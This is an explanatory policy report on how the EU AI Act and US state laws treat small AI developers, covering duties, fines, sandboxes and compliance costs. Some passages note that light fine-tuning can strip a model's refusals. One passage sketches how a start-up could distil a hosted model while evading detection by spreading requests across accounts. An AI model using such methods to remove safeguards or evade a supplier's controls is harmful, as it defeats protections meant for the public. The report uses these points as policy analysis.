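Small firms and university groups have adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily. The EU's AI Act makes some mitigations compulsory for companies of every size, but makes it easier for small ones to comply. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so older summaries of small firms' duties are often out of date.

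### Duties depend on use and role

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It requires chatbots to make clear that they are not people, and it places almost no duties on spam filters.

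The Act also divides duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The software company that built the plumbing supplier's chatbot is therefore a provider, although it trained no model. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works, test it and make human oversight possible. A deployer has fewer duties, including following the provider's instructions, assigning a competent person to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

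Some American laws exempt smaller developers entirely, but the EU AI Act does not. A start-up with 12 staff and a turnover of €2 million that sells a tool for ranking job applicants would have the full list of provider duties, while a bank with 50,000 staff would have hardly any for its spam filter.

A small firm can also become a provider without meaning to. If the plumbing supplier started using its chatbot to rank job applicants, it would be putting the system to a high-risk use and could take on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider in such cases to share documentation, known faults and access for testing. But that duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many software companies will probably add such a clause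 to their terms, which would leave the supplier with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

### Relief for smaller firms, article by article

Article 11 lets SMEs provide the required technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must design. The documentation must still show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and outside assessors must accept the form. The start-up would have less to write but would still have to test its tool.

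Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and responsibility within the firm. The provider can scale these procedures to its size as long as it keeps the necessary rigour. Article 63 lets some firms handle certain elements in a simplified way. Originally, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could do this. The Omnibus extended the option to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, which are broadly companies connected to them by large shareholdings. A start-up with 12 staff could therefore lose this relief if a big software company holds 30 percent of it.

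Articles 57, 58 and 62 of the Act cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. Article 62 gives SMEs priority access if they meet the entry criteria. Article 58 calls for free access for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs, and a decision on each application within three months. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

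Article 62 also reduces SMEs' fees for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. This does not help the recruitment start-up, which can assess its own tool. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The lower fees matter more to a small maker of medical devices.

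The Omnibus extended some of this relief to small mid-caps. The Council of the EU describes these as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since the Omnibus |
| Quality system in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified elements of the quality system | Yes, without partner or linked enterprises | No |
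| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in a sandbox run by the EU's AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Free access to sandboxes | Yes, apart from exceptional costs | No |
| Lower assessment fees | Yes | No |
| Lower of the two maximum fines | For all infringements | Not for banned practices |

Companies also have to check which definition of a small mid-cap applies. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) reports a separate deal that raises the limits to 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover for financial and other laws. A firm with 900 staff could count as a small mid-cap under those laws but not under the AI Act.

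### Fines for small and large firms

The maximum fine for most companies is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs it is the lower of the two. The table applies the limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties* to three invented companies.

| Infringement | SME, €2 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €10 billion |
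|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice (€35 million or 7%) | €140,000 | €35 million | €700 million |
| Breach of provider or deployer duties (€15 million or 3%) | €60,000 | €3 million | €300 million |
| False or incomplete information to authorities (€7.5 million or 1%) | €20,000 | €1 million | €100 million |

The lower cap means that the small firm and the large company risk the same percentage of their turnover. Without it, the small firm could face a fine of €35 million, 17.5 times its turnover. But the maximum fine can rise sharply when a firm outgrows the SME category. If a company with a turnover of €50 million hired enough staff to leave the category, its maximum fine for a banned practice would jump from €3.5 million to €35 million.

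The lower cap also gives the smallest firms a weak financial reason to comply. Suppose compliance costs the recruitment start-up €29,300 a year, an estimate explained below. With a maximum fine of €60,000, complying would save money only if its yearly chance of being fined were above 49 percent. For the large company, with a maximum fine of €300 million, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough. Authorities may well impose less than the maximum.

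Besides imposing fines, authorities can order a company to withdraw a product, which would probably worry a firm with a single product more than a €60,000 fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and when

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Its recitals attribute the delay to those rules to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. The main dates are now as follows.

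| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a working sandbox |
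| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Much of the relief therefore has no practical effect yet, because the duties it eases start in December 2027 or later.

The AI literacy duty already applies to nearly every firm that uses AI at work. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The final law keeps a weaker duty on companies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples. For the plumbing supplier, a short session on the chatbot's typical mistakes might be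 enough.

The new ban on sexual images requires more of small firms. It covers tools made to produce such images, as well as tools that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The recitals mention data cleaning, refusal training, filters and detection of abuse as possible safeguards. The ban applies even to a two-person start-up that adapts an open image model, but whether its safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how it distributes the system.

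### Developers and adapters of general-purpose models

The Act treats a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A DNA model such as Evo 2 would not normally meet this test, even if it raised biosecurity concerns.

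The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models can skip most of the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a higher threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

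The compute thresholds partly separate developers by how much money they have. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, reaching the lower threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $210,000, and reaching the higher one of 10^25 costs about $21 million. A start-up would therefore need a large investment only to reach the higher threshold. But the thresholds don't depend on staff or turnover, so a well-funded company with 40 people could have the same duties as Google.

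A firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally falls outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it only has to document its changes and the new training data, unless the model poses systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

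The online pharmacy that fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 conversations is nowhere near the limit. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. An original model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have taken:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the pharmacy trains on the whole set three times, it uses:

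6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10^17 operations

The pharmacy would have to do more than 300,000 times as much training to become a provider of the model. If an adapter can't find out how much computation the original took, the threshold under the European Commission (2025) guidelines is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original poses systemic risk.

This rule is convenient for small firms but a poor measure of danger. Even a little fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals, so a firm could release a model with almost no safeguards without taking on any of a model provider's duties. A lower compute limit would not solve this, because it would cover thousands of harmless modifications before it reached the smallest dangerous ones. A rule based on what the modification does would be more precise, but firms would need to test their modified models to know whether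 it applied to them.

The firm would still have duties for the system it builds with the model. For example, if the pharmacy's chatbot were used to prioritize callers for ambulances, it could count as high-risk no matter how little the pharmacy had fine-tuned the model.

SMEs that provide general-purpose models also don't get the lower cap on fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined €15 million, 250 times the €60,000 maximum for the recruitment start-up. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is unlikely.

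The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and it can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

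### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way, which may be harder for a small developer without lawyers.

The Code's safety chapter allows signatories that are SMEs or small mid-caps to comply in simpler ways and permits exemptions from some reporting commitments. They can also ask the AI Office for support with model evaluations. These concessions will help few companies, because few small developers train models with systemic risk. Those that do could cause as much harm as a larger developer, which is a good reason not to excuse them from the evaluations.

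The Commission's first list of the Code's signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names. They included smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

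### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost differ widely, mainly because they count different things. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates additional costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives about €29,300 a year per system.

The second figure closely matches one from a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. For a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, the study estimated the yearly cost of meeting the requirements at €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost. This is the full cost for a company that does none of the required work already, so a company that tests its system and keeps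 good records would pay less.

A quality management system costs much more. The same study estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that an SME with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000. That is almost exactly the study's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. The Center and the Commission were therefore using much the same data, but the lower figure left out the quality management system.

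For the recruitment start-up, €29,300 is about 1.5 percent of turnover. If it also had to build a quality system at the highest estimate, its first-year bill would be about €430,000, or 22 percent of turnover. Few firms of that size could pay that. The simplified quality system in Article 63 is therefore potentially the most valuable relief in the Act. If it halved the set-up cost, it would save between €96,500 and €165,000, more than the start-up's maximum fine for a breach of its duties. The actual saving depends on the Commission's guidelines about which elements firms can simplify.

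All these figures are forecasts made before firms had to comply. Wages, the number of systems a firm sells and help from shared templates could change the result, and none of the estimates include the value of the harm that compliance prevents.

### Sandboxes and help desks in use

Few firms have used an AI Act sandbox so far. Ahern (2025) found only one operating in August 2025, in Spain. Five other countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had not announced any. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, still described Spain as the most advanced country in April 2026. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems.

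Twelve places are very few for a country of Spain's size, but a sandbox can also help firms that never enter it. In December 2025, the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines based on what it learned, which any firm can read. One worked example of how to document a hiring tool could save hundreds of start-ups from working it out separately.

Marcelin also cites studies suggesting that sandboxes for financial technology reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment. Firms admitted to a sandbox may already have been more promising than others, so the sandbox may not have caused all of the improvement. It is also unclear whether sandboxes made the products safer. A poorly funded authority could offer little supervision, and firms might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. The World Bank has warned that administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh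 the benefits.

The Omnibus gave countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes. That leaves four months before the rules on hiring and credit tools start. A start-up that applied on the first day and waited three months for an answer would have about a month to learn from the sandbox before it had to comply.

Online advice can reach far more firms. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes a compliance checker, a searchable version of the Act and a form for asking experts questions. The checker could be especially useful to a firm like the plumbing supplier, which may only need to learn that it has few duties. But the existence of these tools doesn't show that small firms use them, and many firms in the OECD's D4SME survey did not know that public support existed.

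### Whether the relief leaves people less protected

A person who loses a job opportunity because of a biased hiring tool suffers the same harm whether the supplier has 12 staff or 12,000. If the smaller supplier keeps less detailed records, the applicant's lawyer and the regulator may find it harder to show what went wrong. Small suppliers may also need more supervision, since they are less likely to employ someone who knows how to test for bias.

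The law addresses part of this criticism. SMEs get simpler paperwork, but the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight remain the same, and under the Omnibus the simplified quality system must not lower the level of protection. Whether this works depends on enforcement, because inspectors with less documentation have to examine the product more closely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

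The delay is a greater threat to protection than the simpler forms. Hiring tools have 16 more months without the high-risk duties, whatever the size of the supplier. A tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 can stay there without meeting those duties, as long as its provider doesn't significantly change its design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off major changes afterwards, including changes that would make a tool safer. Most software needs updates, so the exemption may not last long, but a small firm that rarely changes its product could benefit for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

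### Whether the relief is large enough to matter

Other critics think the EU has given small firms too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. ACT, a trade group for app developers, says the Omnibus addresses several of its members' concerns about disproportionate duties but leaves gaps, and that its members would benefit from further cuts.

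The start-up's costs support some of this criticism. A shorter form saves a few days of writing, but the firm still has to find suitable data, test for bias and correct any it finds. If the EU removed that work, it would remove the protection too. So the relief can make a large difference only where paperwork is a large part of the cost, as it probably is for the quality system.

The relief matters little to most small firms because they don't provide high-risk systems. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, for example, has nothing to document under Article 11. A clear statement that most of the Act doesn't apply to it might help it more than lighter duties would.

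Companies differ on whether they want less regulation. Interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), with companies of various sizes and civil society groups, found both support for a reliable, EU-wide standard and fundamental opposition to the Act. The researchers chose participants to get a wide range of views, so the interviews don't show which view is more common.

### What happened to small firms under the GDPR

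The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effects. It has few concessions for small firms. Companies with fewer than 250 staff don't have to keep certain records unless they process personal data more than occasionally, as nearly every firm with customers or employees does. The maximum fine for companies of any size is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

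Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies in 61 countries by their exposure to the GDPR. They estimated that exposure reduced profits by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent on average. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. Some of the apps that left may have been no loss, because they may have collected data that users would rather have kept private. But the fall in new apps suggests that the law also deterred developers who had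 not yet done anything wrong.

Small suppliers can lose customers even if they comply. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the GDPR took effect, and that the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers. The number of suppliers later recovered, so that decline may have been temporary.

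Hiring tools could follow the same pattern. An employer worried about its own duties may prefer a well-known supplier to a start-up whose tool is equally fair, because it can't easily check either tool. Mills notes that deployers can't pass their compliance risk on to vendors, which gives deployers a reason to be cautious. Simplified documentation could then lose the start-up sales if customers see it as a sign of weaker safeguards.

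The AI Act should affect fewer small firms than the GDPR did, because almost every business holds personal data but only a minority provide high-risk AI systems. Small firms that do provide them get a lower cap on fines and simpler procedures. Their burden could still be heavier than the GDPR's average, because they must handle data properly and also show that their product works safely. Economists can't measure the effect on suppliers of hiring and credit tools until after the December 2027 deadline, and even then a rush to launch before it could hide an early fall in new products.

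## United States rules that spare smaller developers

The EU's AI Act gives small companies lighter duties, but the main American laws on advanced AI impose none on most of them. Congress has passed no general AI law, so the binding rules come mainly from the states. California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models, while Colorado regulates AI that helps make important decisions about people, whoever developed it. In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary agreement with six very large companies.

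### Whom California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk, so reaching it costs about $210 million at the same processor speed and price.

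A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this test focuses compliance on the largest AI companies. Because affiliates count, a rich company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models through a small subsidiary.

A smaller frontier developer is therefore small only by the standards of the AI industry. A start-up that has raised $1 billion, trained one huge model and sold very little would qualify. With each new frontier model, a smaller developer must publish a short report that gives the developer's contact details and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or 24 hours if people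 are in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them.

None of this requires the start-up to test its model for dangerous capabilities. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. If the start-up published no report, California's attorney general could not fine it under the penalty clause, although an employee could still sue over retaliation.

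### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, shows that the amended law copies much of SB 53, including both thresholds. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shows the remaining differences.

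| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Short report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Incident reports | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | No section on this |
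| Safety framework and risk summaries | Large only | Large only |
| Ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | Large only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, large only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large only |

New York also exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research on AI. Few could afford to cross the compute threshold anyway.

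The original RAISE Act required yearly independent audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version does neither. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the state scaled back the bill after pressure from the technology industry. The audits and the prohibition would have applied only to large developers, so dropping them did not ease the rules for small ones.

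Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The laws therefore don't cover the plumbing supplier or toy makers such as FoloToy. It is less clear whether they cover a firm that fine-tunes a model already above the computing threshold. Both laws count the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes, so the fine-tuned model could count as a new frontier model. But they also refer to the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that someone else's training doesn't count. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

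### Colorado and its exemption for small deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's first AI law, had no compute threshold. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and describe their systems on their websites.

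Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the programme, the yearly assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it only for purposes the developer had disclosed, and passed on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer supplied. For example, a letting agency with 30 staff could rely on the assessment that came with its tenant-screening tool. If it retrained the tool on data about its past tenants, it would lose the exemption, because the developer's assessment would no longer describe the tool it was using. Even with the exemption, the agency had to tell applicants about the AI, explain rejections and offer an appeal.

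The law never took full effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's legal challenge delays it.

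The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the new law has no exemption for small deployers. However, lawmakers also dropped the three duties from which small deployers had been exempt. The remaining duties are close to what the letting agency would have had to do anyway. It must tell applicants that it uses AI, explain a rejection within 30 days, let them correct their data and offer a human review where this is "commercially reasonable", a condition that may excuse some small firms. Larger deployers benefit most, because they no longer need the risk programme or yearly assessments.

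A different clause may help small deployers more than the exemption did. If a developer's own conduct leads to illegal discrimination and the customer used the tool as intended, a contract can't make the customer cover the developer's share of the damages. A letting agency, for example, would have little power to negotiate such a term out of a software company's standard contract.

Enforcement looks limited. The attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and the state set aside only $46,190 for the law's first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. According to the National Law Review, firms no longer get legal protection for following a recognised risk management framework, so small firms have one less reason to adopt such a framework.

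### The White House accord

The White House accord has no size threshold because it covers only the companies that signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, though some reports list xAI instead of SpaceX.

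On 3 December the companies agreed to their first deadlines. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. There are no penalties for being late. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies have thus promised outside audits, which New York had just removed from its law, and each will choose and pay its own auditor.

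Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the accord, although both have published safety frameworks. Mistral and Cohere are also outside it, as are all the Chinese developers. The accord covers some open-weight models, because it includes Nvidia and Meta, which have both released open weights. It does not cover start-ups, university groups, those who adapt existing models, or firms that build products on the six companies' models. A small firm that rents Claude or GPT may benefit indirectly if an auditor finds a fault that the developer then fixes.

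### Are the most capable models the most dangerous?

The case for sparing smaller developers rests on three premises: the most capable models pose the greatest dangers, only well-resourced developers can build them, and the burdens of imposing duties on everyone else would outweigh the benefits.

SB 53 addresses disasters that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Capability clearly matters for these, because a model that can't plan an attack is little use to an attacker, however few safeguards it has. When government testers had models attack a simulated company network, the most capable American models got much further than the Chinese open-weight ones.

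But an attacker also needs a model that doesn't refuse. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, so a slightly weaker model with poor safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than the best model on the market. SB 53's thresholds don't depend on a model's safeguards.

The thresholds also miss specialised models. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. At six operations per parameter for each nucleotide, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 percent of the threshold. Even a much larger version would fall outside SB 53, which covers only models designed for general use.

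California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models could become as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He then convened a group of experts to develop a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Yet he signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In the bill's text, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new laws might then be necessary.

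Falling behind the frontier doesn't make a model less dangerous in itself. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2027, an equally capable model could give the same help in 2029, even if much better models exist by then. Defences may improve in the meantime. Software companies can take just weeks to patch the flaws that a hacking model exploits, but vaccines and protective equipment take longer.

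### Do dangerous models need great resources?

Developing a capability first usually costs more than catching up later. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, performance that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in 16 months, so a developer could then reach it without crossing the threshold. The computing cost would fall from about $830 million to $210 million even if processors became no cheaper.

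Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can make catching up even cheaper. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on examples produced with its much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from an American mathematics contest, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. This shows that some abilities that are hard to develop can be copied cheaply, though it doesn't prove that a small model can learn every dangerous skill this way.

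Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, which leaves lawmakers little time to respond. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Even with a gap that long, if a closed model with a dangerous new hacking skill comes out in January 2027, an open-weight model could match it by August, before California has finished its next yearly review of SB 53's definitions.

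Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmarks, and a developer can do well on those without matching its rivals in practical work. A short lag doesn't prove that small companies can catch up, because many of the followers are large. Alibaba and Tencent have far more than $500 million in revenue.

The revenue test matters for Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue of $105 million appears to put it well below the threshold for 2026. That year it released GLM-5.3, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai would have had no duties under SB 53 unless training the model took more than 10^26 operations. In that case it would have had to publish the short report, but SB 53 set no fine for failing to do so. Even if Z.ai's revenue had been above the threshold, California would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

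### How a capability reaches a developer with no duties

Suppose a start-up with 40 staff wants to sell a model that finds security flaws. It downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The start-up then pays for access to a leading hosted model and collects 500,000 worked solutions to security problems, each 4,000 tokens long. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, these 2 billion tokens cost $50,000. Training the open-weight model on them three times takes:

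6 × 70 billion × 6 billion = 2.5 × 10^21 operations

At the same processor prices, this costs about $5,000. The start-up has spent $55,000 on data and computing, and the total computation, including the original training, is about 6 percent of SB 53's threshold. The company that made the hosted model needed a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports, but the start-up needs none of these under California's or New York's law, even if it publishes the weights.

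The distilled model would probably be weaker than the hosted one. The supplier might detect the bulk requests and close the account, since leading developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. But the start-up could spread its requests over several accounts, and the distilled model would have none of the supplier's filters or account checks. The supplier can therefore guard against distillation only while the requests pass through its own service.

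The original text of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed this clause, and according to JD Supra, California's law doesn't explicitly cover distilled models either.

The old clause would not have covered the start-up, however. The start-up spent far less than $5 million on its own computing, and the original law's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models that a large developer distilled from its own best model. To cover the start-up, a law would need to drop the company-size test for distilled models or make the supplier responsible for preventing distillation.

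### Would wider duties cost more than they save?

Imposing heavy duties on every developer would probably cost more than it saved. Suppose 1,000 small developers each spent $50,000 a year on a safety programme, or $50 million in total. To justify that cost, the programmes would have to cut the yearly chance of a disaster causing $1 billion in damage by five percentage points. That is a lot to expect if most of the developers make harmless models, such as ones that sort invoices.

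The result changes if the duties apply only to developers whose models are dangerous. If there are 20 of them, their programmes cost $1 million a year. A basic check to find them, at $2,000 for each of the 1,000 developers, adds $2 million. The total of $3 million is worth spending if it reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.3 percentage points. All these numbers are invented, and a serious test for biological risks would cost much more than $2,000. Still, most of the saving comes from picking the right developers, and some small developers may have dangerous models.

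Some duties are also light enough for almost any developer to meet. The short report that SB 53 requires from smaller frontier developers would take a day or two to write. It would take little extra work to extend this requirement to any developer that publishes a capable model and add a line on which safety tests the developer ran. Hundreds of Chinese models were released with no safety disclosure, so even that line would give a firm choosing a model new information.

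### The charge that large labs write the rules for their rivals

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit their interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for espionage, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were using dubious studies to regulate open-source models out of existence.

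A rule can burden open-weight developers without mentioning them. If a law required every developer to monitor how people use its models or to withdraw a faulty one, Anthropic could comply but an open-weight developer could not. Large labs sell access to closed models, so they would gain customers if free alternatives disappeared.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. The law as passed supports his reply, since it bans no open-weight release and its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies can easily afford the duties, though. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, while the EU can fine a general-purpose model's provider 3 percent or more.

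A company can also have a selfish reason for saying something true. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, for example, but others found GLM-5.3 worrying too. The charge of capture is a good reason to look for independent tests, but it is not evidence of what they will find.

The clearest sign of industry influence in these laws is that large developers got lighter rules for themselves. After industry pressure, New York dropped audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, neither of which would have affected small rivals. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports, however, that the White House is considering making the accord binding. If the six signatories' January standards became law for everyone, smaller and open-weight developers would have to follow rules designed around companies with large safety teams. A binding version could still keep a size threshold.

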